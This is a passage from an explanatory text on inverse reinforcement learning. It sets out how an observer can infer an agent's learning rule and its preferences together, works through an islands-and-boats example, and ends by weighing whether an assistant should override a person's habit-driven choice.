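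The commuting task doesn't show whether people distinguish between kinds of habit. A successor agent and a model-free agent would both ignore the new shortcut, since neither had ever travelled that way. They would behave differently if the reward at the end of the route changed, and an observer inferring preferences would need to know which of them the commuter resembled.

### Inferring the rule and the rewards together

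The known-reward tasks in the work of Reddy and Shah suggest a practical procedure. An observer can apply it to the islands agent as follows:

1. List the candidate rules, including mixtures if the agent is a person. Here the candidates are model-based, successor and model-free agents, with equal probabilities.
2. Find changes that would make them choose differently, using rewards whose value to the agent is already known. With people, this might be money.
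3. Let the agent learn about each change away from the start, then ask it to choose an island without sailing there, so that its visit counts and stored values for the islands stay the same.
4. Update the probability of every combination of rule and rewards together, instead of settling on a rule first.
5. Let the agent gain new experience, update the simulated counts and values accordingly, and check whether the surviving candidates still predict its choices.

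The three changes in the boats' rewards described earlier are enough to tell the learning rules apart. In order, a model-based agent chooses B, B and A; a successor agent chooses B, A and B; and a model-free agent chooses A every time.

Suppose the agent chooses B, A and B. With β = 10, it follows its own rule's prediction about 85% of the time, so the probability that it is a successor agent rises from one third to 0.94. The observer can now return to whether the agent's unknown preferences are R1 or R2. If the agent sails to A, the probability of R1 rises to 0.81, whereas without the tests it would have stayed at 0.5.

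The last step matters because the correct inference can change. After the agent has taken its new favourite boats on enough trips, its counts reflect those choices, and a choice of A becomes evidence for R2. An observer who remembered only that this was a successor agent would then get the preferences backwards.

The list of candidate rules may also be incomplete. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no behavioural model of people will ever be free of error, except perhaps in narrow domains. If the best rule on the list predicts new choices poorly, the observer should extend the list before trusting the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which reducing the error in the behavioural model reduced the error in the inferred rewards, so improving the list can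 help even if it remains imperfect.

Even if the rule is right, choices alone don't show whether an agent has a strong preference or just chooses consistently, and they don't reveal rewards that always cancel out. A successor agent's choice of island gives no evidence of how it values boats that its counts leave out. The procedure also assumes that the agent uses the same rule for money as for everything else it cares about, but a person with different habits in different parts of life may not.

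### Whether an outdated choice expresses a preference

When the successor agent with preferences R1 sails to A although it could have sailed to B, economists who infer preferences directly from choices would say that it prefers A. Armstrong and Mindermann object that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't mean that someone wanted to fail. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who misses a deadline after working late into the night. An observer who ignored the student's poor estimate of the time needed might conclude that the student enjoys losing sleep.

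What an agent likes is distinct from what it chooses as a means of getting it. The successor agent's choice of A over B reflects a current preference for A2 over B2, because the agent multiplies its counts by its present rewards. But the choice also depends on a false prediction that these are the boats it will take. The model-free agent's choice reveals even less about its current preferences, since it reflects rewards that the boats no longer give.

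An assistant that knew all this could take the successor agent to B, where it would get 0.85 from B1 instead of 0.675 from A1. The case for overruling a person's choice is weaker, because the observer may have assumed the wrong learning rule, and the person may like the familiar island for reasons that aren't on the observer's list. Gershman and colleagues also point out that habits save effort, so someone might reasonably accept a slightly worse result to avoid thinking about it.

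A safer approach is to show the person what has changed and let them choose again. If they switch to B while their liking for each boat stays the same, the first choice probably came from an outdated prediction. If they stay with A after a few trips to both islands, the observer has better reason to think they want something there. The test is imperfect because new experience can change what people like as well as what they expect.
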